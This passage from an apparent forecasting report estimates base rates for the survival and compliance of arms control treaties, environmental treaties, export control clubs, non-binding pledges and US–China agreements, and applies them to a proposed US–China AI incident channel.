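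No party withdrew from any of the eight treaties during its first ten years in force. Those 73 treaty-years without a withdrawal are compatible, at the 95% level, with an exit rate of up to 4% a year. Both withdrawals came after about thirty years, whereas fragile agreements usually end early. The likely reason is that both treaties restricted particular weapons while the threats changed. George W. Bush wanted defences against missiles from countries other than Russia, and Donald Trump cited China's missiles as well as Russian cheating when he left the INF Treaty. An AI accord that names particular models or amounts of computing power could become outdated much sooner.

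Violations have rarely ended a treaty quickly. The Soviet Union admitted in 1989 that its radar near Krasnoyarsk broke the ABM Treaty, which lasted another thirteen years. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty. Russia first denied that the missile existed and later denied that its range broke the treaty, and the United States did not leave until 2019. A forecaster who hears of a violation should therefore lower their estimate of compliance much more than their estimate of the treaty's chance of surviving the next year or two.

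These percentages look more precise than they are. The same two governments signed all ten treaties, and the treaties' outcomes were linked. For example, Russia abandoned START II because the United States had left the ABM Treaty. I would treat the table as perhaps three or four independent cases.

Conditions have also worsened since most of these treaties began. Sobhan's *New START* (2026) reports that the treaty's expiry left the United States and Russia with no limits on their nuclear stockpiles for the first time in decades. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) notes that Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing the main limits, and that no negotiations are under way with either Russia or China. On 19 November 2026, the leaders of the United States, Russia and China promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but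 set no timetable. Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The prospects for binding limits are therefore worse than the historical average, but governments are still willing to make promises to talk that commit them to little, and the incident channel is closer to that kind of promise.

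### Multilateral conventions and the ban on cluster munitions

Multilateral conventions stay in force longer, at least formally. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has about 190 parties, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons, which differ greatly in how they check compliance, have been in force since 1975 and 1997 respectively.

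The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention have all had serious violations. Wasil and colleagues describe a secret Iranian nuclear programme that an opposition group exposed in 2002, Syria's use of chemical weapons, and a Soviet biological weapons programme that defectors revealed. A treaty's long survival is weak evidence of compliance, because a government that cheats in secret has little reason to draw attention by withdrawing.

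Multilateral treaties can also remain in force after important members leave. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020 and Russia followed in 2021, but it is still in force among the remaining parties. Under the definition of survival used here, which requires the main parties to stay, the treaty failed after nearly nineteen years, though a forecaster who checked only whether it was in force would count it as a success.

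The largest military powers never joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and the ones that fail to explode can kill civilians decades later. The UN forum on conventional weapons works by consensus, so a single government could block a ban there. In 2007 a group of states led by Norway began separate talks, the Oslo Process. As Wan and colleagues explain, these states agreed on the goal before negotiating, set a two-year deadline, allowed votes and included civil society groups. They had a text by May 2008, and the convention entered into force in August 2010.

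Wan and colleagues count 111 signatories to the convention banning cluster munitions. The Congressional Research Service lists the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and Egypt among the countries that did not join the talks or the convention. Russia and Ukraine, neither of them a member, have used cluster munitions in their war. Even members may use some advanced munitions that can find and hit a single target, because the convention exempts them.

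The article recommends the same route for autonomous weapons and argues that the convention has damaged the reputations of governments that use cluster munitions. It does not measure that damage, but the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines provides some evidence that a treaty can influence countries that have not joined it. The United States never joined that ban, yet Barack Obama brought US policy outside the Korean Peninsula into line with its main requirements in 2014. Trump cancelled the policy in 2020, and Joe Biden largely restored it in 2022. The treaty's influence seems to have depended on who was president. Members can also leave, and in 2025 Lithuania became the first country to withdraw from the cluster munitions convention.

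A coalition treaty on AI would probably follow the same course. Governments could agree on it fairly quickly, most members would comply because they would have little to give up, and it would last. Forecasters should give a much lower probability to the treaty changing what the United States and China do. The precedent is of almost no use for forecasting the incident channel, which cannot exist without both countries.

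### Agreements to warn each other

The closest precedents in arms control limit no weapons at all. The Congressional Research Service lists seven US–Soviet agreements on communication and the prevention of accidents:

- the hotline (1963)
- the agreement on nuclear accidents (1971)
- the agreement on incidents at sea (1972)
- the agreement on preventing nuclear war (1973)
- the nuclear risk reduction centres (1987)
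- advance notice of missile launches (1988)
- the agreement on dangerous military activities (1989)

All seven agreements took effect within a year of signing, and neither government appears to have ended any of them. They have outlasted the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START.

These agreements were easier to keep because they required little. The 1988 agreement requires at least 24 hours' notice before either side launches a long-range missile. The Christian Science Monitor's *Geneva Summit. Key nuclear arms control treaties signed by US and USSR* summarises the 1971 agreement as covering unidentified objects on early warning systems as well as nuclear accidents. Those triggers are much clearer than the undefined "incident" in the AI channel.

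The list leaves out the joint missile-warning centre of 2000, which never opened. Masters and Baumgartner, in *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Arms Control*, attribute its failure partly to Russian concerns about US missile defence research. With the centre included, seven of eight arrangements (88%) took effect. Because there are so few cases, a forecaster might apply Laplace's rule, a standard correction that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure and lowers the estimate to 80%.

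For the incident channel, 80% is a better starting point than any figure from the treaties that limited weapons, but it is probably too high. An agreement can be in force without anyone using it, and the question requires public evidence of use during 2028. All seven successes also involved Moscow, and Beijing may treat such channels differently.

The summary row covers the treaties that limited weapons or explosions, with survival counted from entry into force and, in brackets, from signature.

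| Class | Agreements | Survival at 5 years | Survival at 10 years | Known major violations | Fit with the incident channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet and US–Russian nuclear treaties | 10 signed, 8 took effect | 88% (60%) | 75% (40%) | 3: the Krasnoyarsk radar, the INF cruise missile (Russia denies it) and the blocked New START inspections | Moderate: a similar rivalry, but binding limits instead of a line for warnings |

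## What environmental treaties and export control arrangements predict

Unlike arms control treaties, which limit weapons that governments own, environmental treaties regulate what private companies make and emit, as many AI treaties would have to. Governments also signed several of them while the science was still uncertain. Export control arrangements are closer to AI in subject matter, since some already cover computer chips. Most agreements of both kinds have lasted, but for reasons that mostly don't apply to an accord between the United States and China.

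### Three environmental treaties and their compliance records

Besides the Montreal Protocol on ozone, the main cases are the Kyoto Protocol, which capped the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries, and the Paris Agreement, under which each country sets its own climate target.

| | Montreal | Kyoto | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | Sept 1987 | Dec 1997 | Dec 2015 |
| In force | Jan 1989 | Feb 2005 | Nov 2016 |
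| Parties | 198 | 192 | 194 after the US exit |
| United States | Ratified in 1988 | Signed, never ratified | Joined in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021, left in 2026 |
| Measured compliance | 130 of 136 parties within their 2025 limits, on figures so far | 36 of 36 full participants, nine of them by using credits | 13 of 195 submitted 2035 targets on time |

The Montreal figures come from the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026). Of the 136 parties that had reported 2025 data by August 2026, six, all developing countries, were over a limit and had not yet explained why. Some of these cases will probably disappear, since five of eight similar cases left over from 2024 did so when governments corrected their figures.

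Measurements of the air have sometimes contradicted what governments report. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues found that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) traced roughly half of the rise to eastern China. Emissions then fell again, but the breach had taken about six years to detect. The Ozone Secretariat describes a similar gap between measured and reported emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas. In November 2026 the parties responded by encouraging governments to share data voluntarily and asking for more research.

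The Montreal Protocol's reporting record is useful for forecasting the incident channel because both involve a promise to pass on information. All 198 parties eventually reported their 2023 figures, but only 163 (82%) met the September deadline. Late figures still help track chemicals, but an alert about an AI incident is of little use if it arrives months later.

All 36 participating countries complied with the Kyoto Protocol in 2008–2012, the first period with binding limits, but this record is less impressive than it looks. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016), which uses final data for the period, reports that nine of them emitted more than they had promised and complied through "flexibility mechanisms", mainly credits for cuts made elsewhere. As a group, the countries beat their target by 2.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent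 a year, but 2.2 billion of that was "hot air", spare allowances that former communist countries had because their economies shrank after 1990. The surplus would also have been about 1 billion tonnes smaller if the United States and Canada had taken part. Removing the hot air or including those two countries would not have been enough on its own to put the group over its limit, but doing both would have, if their effects simply add up.

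The score also leaves out the countries with the most to lose from complying. The United States, which produced 36% of industrialised countries' carbon dioxide in 1990, never joined. Canada was far above its target and withdrew in 2012, before anyone could find it in breach. Almost any treaty that is easy to leave will have a high compliance rate if a forecaster counts only the parties that stayed.

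The Paris Agreement requires governments to submit climate targets but not to meet them. Even so, Carbon Brief found that only 13 parties submitted their 2035 targets by the February 2025 deadline.

### Why the Montreal Protocol held

Most explanations of the Montreal Protocol's success involve substitutes, trade measures and money, and a simple model shows how these work together. Suppose switching to safer chemicals costs a country c, members offer it aid worth f, and it would lose trade worth t·s by staying out, where s is the share of the world market inside the treaty. The country does at least as well by joining when f + t·s ≥ c. The model omits the benefit to the ozone layer because a small country gets nearly the same protection whether it joins or not.

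If c is 10, f is 4 and t is 12, joining pays once members make up half of the market. If better substitutes cut c to 7, joining pays once members make up a quarter. Each new member also raises s, which makes staying out more expensive for the remaining non-members.

Substitutes lowered c. Chemical companies were developing replacements for CFCs by the late 1980s, and a generation later replacements were also being developed for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), coolants that warm the climate but don't harm ozone. The parties added HFCs to the treaty through the Kigali Amendment of 2016. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), substitutes existed for many uses of HFCs, so the Montreal Protocol's limits on production and consumption suited them better than the climate treaties' focus on emissions. Almost all parties have met their first HFC targets, and world production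 and consumption peaked in 2023.

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries outside the treaty. Starting in 1990, members had to stop importing CFCs from those countries, and later restrictions covered exports and products such as refrigerators.

Poorer countries also got more time to comply and financial help. IISD's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* traces the grace period for developing countries to the principle that richer countries should act first. China and India joined only after the parties agreed in 1990 to create a Multilateral Fund, China in 1991 and India in 1992. Contributions to the fund had reached nearly $5.1 billion by May 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Facts and figures on ozone protection*. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, almost half of it unspent money from earlier years.

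This explains India's decision to join better than it explains the United States'. Cass Sunstein argued in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the United States supported Montreal because it expected the benefits to exceed the costs. US government estimates put the benefits to Americans, mostly from avoided skin cancers, at over $1 trillion and the costs at about $21 billion, even if the United States cut CFCs alone. The estimates he used for Kyoto showed a net loss to the United States of around $300 billion. If Sunstein is right, the Montreal treaty's most important member would have cut much of its CFC use anyway, and this kind of selection effect makes high compliance weak evidence that a treaty changed its members' behavior.

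The two explanations are compatible. The United States joined out of self-interest, while trade measures and funding brought in countries that had less to gain. For an AI accord, a forecaster should first ask whether the United States and China would each find the required steps worthwhile alone. Trade measures are much less likely to move either of them than to move a small country.

### How the climate treaties lost the United States

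The US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to 0 in 1988. In July 1997 it voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any climate treaty that bound the United States unless developing countries also made new commitments over the same period. Negotiators agreed on the Kyoto Protocol five months later without such commitments. Bill Clinton's administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Fossil fuels had no cheap substitute, and Kyoto imposed no trade penalty on countries that stayed out.

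The Senate was willing to approve some environmental treaties. In 2022 it approved the Kigali Amendment by 69 votes to 27, which also binds China and India, on later schedules. Other countries have joined gradually. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment by November 2026, so 11% had still not ratified it after ten years.

Barack Obama was able to join the Paris Agreement without a Senate vote partly because its targets weren't binding, and Donald Trump could then leave without a vote too. The United States left in November 2020, rejoined under Joe Biden in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. That is two exits in about nine years of membership, an exit rate of roughly 22% a year.

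That rate doesn't apply to the incident channel, because both exits followed a change of party in the White House and Trump agreed to the channel himself. The next president takes office on 20 January 2029, about three weeks after the forecasting question closes. The Paris exits are therefore strong evidence that AI accords resting on a president's authority may not last ten years, but only weak evidence that the channel will end before 2029.

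### Which AI accord would have Montreal's conditions

Environmental treaties are attractive precedents for AI partly because some of them can adapt as technology changes. By a two-thirds vote, parties to the Montreal Protocol can speed up cuts in chemicals it already covers, and the change binds every party without further ratification. Adding new chemicals, as the Kigali Amendment did, does require ratification. An AI treaty whose technical thresholds could be changed by vote would be less likely to become outdated in the way the ABM and INF treaties did.

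The main objection to comparing AI accords with Montreal is rivalry. Governments could change refrigerator coolants without fear of losing a war. A government that stopped training a powerful AI model might well fear what a rival would do with one, and there is not yet a safer substitute for the most capable models. A cap on training would therefore have a very high c, and neither aid nor trade measures would be likely to offset it for the United States or China. Montreal is also an unusually successful treaty, as the studies pooled by Hoffman and colleagues suggest.

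A common testing standard for AI products sold across borders comes closest to Montreal's conditions. A tested model can usually replace an untested one, so c is modest. Members could bar companies from selling untested models in their markets, which would matter a great deal if the members included the European Union or the United States. Richer members could pay for testing laboratories elsewhere. The standard would be weakest for models that anyone can download, since a market ban does little to stop people from using them.

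The incident channel needs none of these conditions. Joining requires almost nothing of the two governments, neither needs aid, and there are no outsiders to penalise. Montreal's success and Kyoto's failure to bring in the United States are therefore weak evidence about whether the channel will work.

### Survival rates for environmental treaties

A rate based only on Montreal, Kyoto and Paris would be biased, because people listing treaties from memory tend to pick famous ones. A better rule is to include every global treaty whose main purpose is to protect the atmosphere. This adds the 1985 Vienna Convention on ozone and the 1992 UN climate convention, both of which required little beyond cooperation and reporting.

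Four of the five agreements (80%) were in force with their main parties five years after taking effect, and three (60%) were after ten years. Kyoto fails at both points because the United States never joined. Paris passes at five years only because the United States had rejoined nine months earlier, and it fails at ten because the United States was no longer a party on 4 November 2026. If a temporary exit counts as a failure, the five-year rate falls to 60%.

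The five treaties amount to two cases, ozone and climate. The ozone treaties kept all their main parties, but the climate treaties that set targets did not. Because the 60% average fits neither pattern, a forecaster should use the costs of the proposed accord to decide which pattern to apply.

### Export controls as suppliers' clubs

From 1950 to 1994, Western allies used CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc and China. The Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) covers missiles, drones and their parts. The Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In all three, members agree on a list of sensitive goods without signing a treaty, and each government applies the list through its own licensing laws.

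Suppliers form these clubs because one country's refusal to sell achieves little if the buyer can turn to another supplier. A text on nuclear proliferation in BlueDot Impact's compilation points out that buyers would otherwise choose the supplier with the weakest conditions. It also warns that refusing to sell becomes less effective as more countries learn to make the technology themselves.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological materials, bring the list of export control arrangements to five, all of which lasted at least ten years. But these are the arrangements people remember, so the list may omit some that failed early. For example, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council agreed on guidelines for arms exports in 1991, but China stopped attending the talks in 1992 after the United States decided to sell fighter jets to Taiwan.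 Including that arrangement, the survival rate is five of six (83%) at both five and ten years. Two of the six ended over about 208 years of combined operation, which gives an annual exit rate of 1%, with a 95% upper limit of about 3%.

The arrangement that failed early is the only one of the six with China as a founding member. It is therefore the most similar to a US–China accord, though a single case is weak evidence.

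Adherence to export control arrangements is almost impossible to score because members decide on licences at their own discretion. A government breaks no rule by approving a sale that the others would refuse. The formal adherence rate for the class must therefore be close to 100%, and it is as uninformative as the compliance rate for the incident channel.

Most clubs also need consensus to change their lists. If each of n members independently has a chance p of objecting to an update, the chance that it passes is (1 − p)ⁿ. With Wassenaar's 42 members and a 5% chance of objection each, only 12% of updates would pass, compared with 86% in a club of three. Real objections aren't independent, and one determined member can block an update alone. Wasil and colleagues note that Russia has been accused of blocking updates to Wassenaar's lists. The Soviet Union had been CoCom's main target, but Russia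 was a founding member of Wassenaar and so gained a veto over new restrictions. These clubs can therefore last for decades while their lists fall behind the technology.

### Allied chip controls and the US rule of November 2026

Of all AI accords, the understandings among the United States, the Netherlands and Japan on selling chipmaking equipment to China most resemble suppliers' clubs. The three countries control much of the supply, China is outside the group, and each government writes its own rules. Because so few countries are involved, they don't need to wait for consensus in Wassenaar.

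National discretion is still a serious weakness. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would give allies 150 days to match US restrictions. If they didn't, the US would apply its own controls to their equipment. The Dutch foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners". ASML, the Dutch company that makes the leading machines for printing chips, got nearly a third of its 2025 revenue from China. Its finance chief argues that further limits would push Chinese rivals to build their own machines faster.

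The Dutch government has opposed the bill without leaving the alliance. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the government joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on chip and AI supply chains, in the same week in June that it was lobbying against the bill. By late November it was considering countermeasures with the EU, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times. Membership of an alliance is therefore poor evidence that a government will accept the next restriction.

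The United States also imposes export controls unilaterally. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of American AI chips in other countries' data centres. The Commerce Department bureau that licenses exports says the aim is to stop companies from getting round existing chip restrictions by renting computing power remotely (BIS, 2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies based in China or certain other countries. That is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work between sites.

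The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. US-based companies are exempt but have reporting duties. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new licence rules. These threats resemble the Montreal Protocol's trade measures, except that the protocol's members agreed on theirs together.

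US chip policy has changed direction several times in two years. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. Four months later, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced presumed refusal with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. The November rule then tightened access in a different way.

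Forecasters should therefore separate the survival of chip controls from the survival of any particular rule. At an exit rate of 1% a year, an arrangement has a 98% chance of lasting to the end of 2028. For the three-country understanding, a 90% to 95% chance that all three governments will still restrict some advanced equipment by then seems more reasonable, because no formal club supports it and the Dutch dispute is serious. The chance that their restrictions will match is much lower, and the history of the clubs provides no rate for estimating it.

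None of this applies to the incident channel. Suppliers' clubs last because their members share a view of an outsider, which has promised nothing and so has nothing to withdraw from. In a US–China accord, China is both a party and the country Washington most wants to restrain, so it can demand concessions, retaliate or withdraw. The November rule matters here mainly as a source of friction, since it took effect about eight weeks after the two governments announced the channel.

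The summary rows measure survival from the same two starting points as the arms control row. Where governments signed nothing, the rows give survival from the start of operation, followed in brackets by survival from the initial agreement.

| Class | Agreements | Survival at 5 years | Survival at 10 years | Known major violations | Fit with the incident channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global treaties on the atmosphere | 5 signed, 5 took effect | 80% (80%) | 60% (60%) | 2: former Soviet states' late CFC phase-out in the 1990s, and the CFC-11 emissions traced partly to eastern China | Weak: the treaties that set targets imposed costs that the channel doesn't |
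| Export control arrangements | 6 agreed, 6 began operating | 83% (83%) | 83% (83%) | No meaningful count, because members license exports at their own discretion | Very weak: China is usually the target, but the fit with allied chip controls is good |

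## What non-binding pledges and earlier US–China agreements predict

Soft law and earlier US–China agreements also fit the incident channel as reference classes. The US–China class is more useful, though it is small and its agreements are hard to score.

### Why governments choose soft law

Treaties take longer to conclude than informal agreements. The Uruguay Round of trade negotiations took eight years, as Raustiala notes in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (2000), whereas leaders can announce a joint statement and act on it the same day. Lipson (1991), in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?*, says informal agreements also let governments avoid both a highly visible national pledge and a fight over ratification. He calls them the most common form of international cooperation and the least studied, which helps explain why nobody has a good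 base rate for them.

Breaking an informal agreement also does less damage than breaking a treaty. A government that breaks a treaty may face retaliation, which usually hurts both sides. Governments that expect occasional breaches may therefore prefer informal agreements.

Non-binding agreements also used to appeal to governments because they could stay secret. Since 2023, US law has required the State Department to send Congress the text of important non-binding agreements and to publish the unclassified ones. If the incident channel has a written text, a forecaster could look for it among the published agreements.

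### Whether governments keep soft law less often

The usual view is that governments take binding promises more seriously. Carnegie Council's *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter* argues that breaking a treaty damages a state's reputation more than breaking a political commitment does. Treaties also do more to shape bureaucratic routines, and courts can sometimes apply them.

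This is difficult to test by comparing compliance rates because many treaties are shallow, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom pointed out. Raustiala gives the example of the whaling treaties, which for most of their history set quotas that roughly matched what whalers wanted to catch, so compliance was almost perfect on paper.

Non-binding pledges can be more ambitious than binding treaties. A 1988 protocol on nitrogen oxides, part of Europe's acid rain convention, required countries to freeze their emissions. Some of them also made a non-binding pledge to cut emissions by 30%. Raustiala concludes that they probably cut more than they would have without the pledge, though he admits this depends on guessing what they would otherwise have done. Countries around the North Sea likewise accepted clearer and more ambitious pollution cuts in non-binding declarations than in treaties, and later made some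 of those cuts binding.

Forecasters can't infer from a lower compliance rate that non-binding pledges are less effective than treaties. Suppose a treaty requires a freeze on emissions and they stay level, while a pledge asks for a 30% cut and they fall by 20%. Governments complied only with the treaty, but it may have changed nothing, while the pledge may have achieved a great deal.

*Form and Substance in International Agreements* (Raustiala 2005) treats an agreement's legal force, depth and monitoring as separate choices. The 2002 US–Russian nuclear treaty was binding but had no verification, while the non-binding Basel Accord of 1988 set demanding capital standards for banks. In Raustiala's earlier article, non-binding promises seemed to work best when governments regularly reviewed their implementation.

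Dinah Shelton reached a similar conclusion in a three-year project on soft law in human rights, the environment, arms control and trade. De Jonge Oudraat and Simmons (1999), in *Commitment and Compliance*, report early findings that compliance improves when promises are specific, reciprocal, monitored and linked to binding law. Promises to refrain from something also had better compliance than promises to act. UN resolutions against driftnet fishing, which were precise, had high compliance, while environmental pledges among Pacific Rim economies had no leader and little follow-up, and largely failed. These are case studies, so they can't establish how much each factor matters. But according to the abstract of Shelton (2000), in *Commitment and Compliance*, the project's leaders had named precision and the type of obligation among the factors they expected to matter, so they didn't identify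 those two only in hindsight.

By these standards, the incident channel is reciprocal but otherwise weak. Its trigger is vague, it requires governments to act, and neither side has announced a review. A forecaster should worry much less about its lack of legal force than about its lack of a regular meeting.

### How Incidents at Sea lasted

The 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea shows how much regular meetings can accomplish. The State Department published it in its treaty series as *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas* (1972), so it isn't soft law, but like the incident channel, it had no inspectors.

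In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped into each other and made threatening manoeuvres. Washington proposed talks in March 1968, Moscow accepted in November 1970, and the two sides signed an agreement in May 1972. According to the Federation of American Scientists, their promises included keeping surveillance ships at a safe distance, not simulating attacks, and usually giving three to five days' notice of dangerous activities. Naval attachés passed on information about incidents, and delegations met every year to review them.

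The agreement came under strain in April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) recounts that the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days around one American ship, and two more later that month. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the Soviets could call a postponement a breach, and that the review was the place to seek redress. The US delegation went to Moscow for the review in May but declined the more lavish entertainment.

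John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at a review meeting, "those practices stopped". Lehman was not a neutral judge, and incidents continued. A Naval Historical Foundation review of Winkler's book, *Incidents at Sea*, mentions more than 300 since 1972 involving the Soviet, Russian or Chinese navies. Still, the two sides kept meeting, and the US Navy reported consultations with Russia in 2021, after the pandemic had prevented them in 2020.

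Chai (2003), in *Application of INCSEA Principles to the Taiwan Strait*, attributes INCSEA's success to a shared interest in protecting ships, simple rules, naval drafters, low publicity, a common vocabulary and the ability to check what had happened. The agreement involved no inspections, but it was not wholly unverified, because each crew could see what the other ship was doing. Foreign observers would not be present to see an accident inside an AI laboratory.

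The US–Soviet model may not suit China. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* argues that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted free navigation, while the United States and China interpret the law of the sea in opposite ways.

### Five agreements between Washington and Beijing

In 1998, the US and Chinese defence ministries promised to meet every year about safety at sea. The agreement is binding. It took effect on signature and appears in the US treaty series as *Maritime matters, military safety* (1998), although Nghiên cứu Biển Đông's *US-China Maritime Military Consultative Agreement (MMCA) 2024* calls it non-binding. But it requires very little. Under the text in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (1998), a side that cannot take part only has to say so in writing, and either side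 can leave on three months' notice.

The simplest measure of compliance is whether the meetings happen. They took place in three of the six years from 2020 to 2025. The Chinese delegation failed to appear in December 2020 after a dispute over the agenda, and there were no meetings in 2022 or 2023. The meetings have since become regular again. The Chinese state media outlet CGTN reports an annual session in November 2025 (*China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting*, 2025) and a working group meeting in May 2026 (CGTN, 2026).

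The United States and China opened a telephone line between their presidents in 1998, and their defence ministries agreed to set up another in February 2008. The defence ministers were using theirs by April of that year. These agreements should be judged by whether calls are answered, and in crises China has often not answered. After NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, Jiang Zemin did not take Bill Clinton's call for several days. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, said in 2021 that the hotline had "rung in an empty room" when Washington tried it. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

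This record has only a limited effect on the forecast, because a scheduled test in 2028 would be enough to resolve the question yes, and US–China phone lines have generally worked in calm periods. The probability that Beijing would answer during an AI emergency is much lower.

In 2014, the United States and China concluded two military memoranda. In one, they agreed to notify each other of major military activities. In the other, they set rules for safe encounters at sea, adding rules for aircraft in 2015. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification* (2014) is voluntary, has no end date and lets either side stop by giving written notice. It calls for a joint assessment every year, but the two sides publish a statement only if both agree.

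Outsiders therefore depend mostly on the Pentagon's figures. In 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the USS *Decatur*. In October 2023 the Pentagon reported more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft over the previous two years, more than in the decade before that. Beijing blamed American reconnaissance flights near its coast. The Pentagon later reported that there were far fewer such intercepts after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to restore military contacts. The memoranda were in force throughout, so political relations seem to explain the change better than the rules do.

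In 2015, under threat of US sanctions, Xi Jinping joined Barack Obama in promising that neither government would steal trade secrets online to help its companies. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage, so whether a theft violates it depends on the hackers' purpose as well as on what they took.

The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that the number of networks compromised each month by 72 suspected Chinese groups had fallen from over 60 in early 2013 to under ten. But the decline began in 2014, before the 2015 pledge, and FireEye also credited public exposure of the hackers and China's military reforms. Another company, CrowdStrike, detected attacks on seven American technology and drug companies within three weeks of the agreement. By late 2018, a senior US intelligence official had said China was well outside the agreement, and prosecutors had charged two men with stealing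 business secrets for China's security ministry, which China denied.

Most plausibly, the pledge contributed to a temporary fall and Beijing was breaking it by 2018. Some of the fall may also have come from a move from careless military hackers to better ones, whom investigators catch less often. The pledge came with a ministerial dialogue and a hotline for cybercrime requests, which is perhaps the closest precedent for the AI channel. A new dialogue replaced the first but apparently met only once, in October 2017, and there is little public sign that anyone used the hotline.

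In the 2020 Phase One trade deal, China promised to buy $200 billion more in American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have at 2017 levels. Unlike the other promises, this one could be checked against trade statistics. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics found that China bought 58% of the roughly $502 billion total it had committed to.

The 58% figure overstates how well China complied with the Phase One trade deal. It divides China's actual purchases, about $291 billion, by everything China committed to buy, about $502 billion. But about $302 billion of that commitment is what China would have bought at 2017 levels. A score that takes depth into account subtracts this baseline from actual purchases and divides the result by the promised increase of $200 billion. That score is slightly below zero, meaning that China bought none of the promised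 increase. The pandemic and the grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX explain part of the shortfall, though the targets were already very ambitious.

China did much better on the commitments that demanded less of it. By October 2020, according to the US government, it had carried out at least 50 of 57 technical commitments on farm trade, such as approving American meat plants. Neither government ended the deal over the shortfall in purchases, although Washington opened an investigation in October 2025. After that month's trade truce, Kelly and Hirson, in *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium*, named Chinese purchases of American farm goods as a sign of whether the truce was holding.

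### Channels that stop without ending

On 5 August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China cancelled three sets of military talks: those between theatre commanders, the annual defence policy talks and the maritime consultations. It also suspended climate talks and cooperation against drugs and other crime. The annual assessment under the 2014 memorandum was supposed to go to the defence policy talks.

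Beijing did not withdraw from the 1998 agreement, and it may not even have violated the terms if it gave written notice that it could not attend. The maritime meetings resumed in April 2024, about twenty months after Beijing cancelled them.

A civilian AI hotline may be no safer from suspension than a military one. Beijing suspended climate talks, which had nothing to do with American ships, because it was using whatever contacts Washington valued as leverage. It could do the same with an AI hotline, even though AI incidents don't raise Chinese officials' long-standing objection to military crisis rules, which they suspect mainly help American forces operate near China's coast.

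The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* records that the United States also suspended contacts, in 1989, and that crises disrupted them in 1999 and 2001. The United States restricted contacts in 2001 after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter. China suspended them in 2008 and 2010 over arms sales to Taiwan. Including the 2022 break, there were five breaks in the 28 years from 1998 to 2025, a rate of about 18% a year. If they lasted ten months on average, contacts were down for about 15% of the period, though the dates of the breaks are debatable.

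The constant exit rate used for treaties is a poor model for channels that can resume after stopping, because it treats every stop as permanent. If a working channel has a chance s of stopping in a given year and a stopped one has a chance r of resuming, the long-run share of years in which it works is r/(r + s). With s at 18% and r at 70%, that share is about 80%. If channels never resumed, the same 18% exit rate would leave only 14% of them working after ten years.

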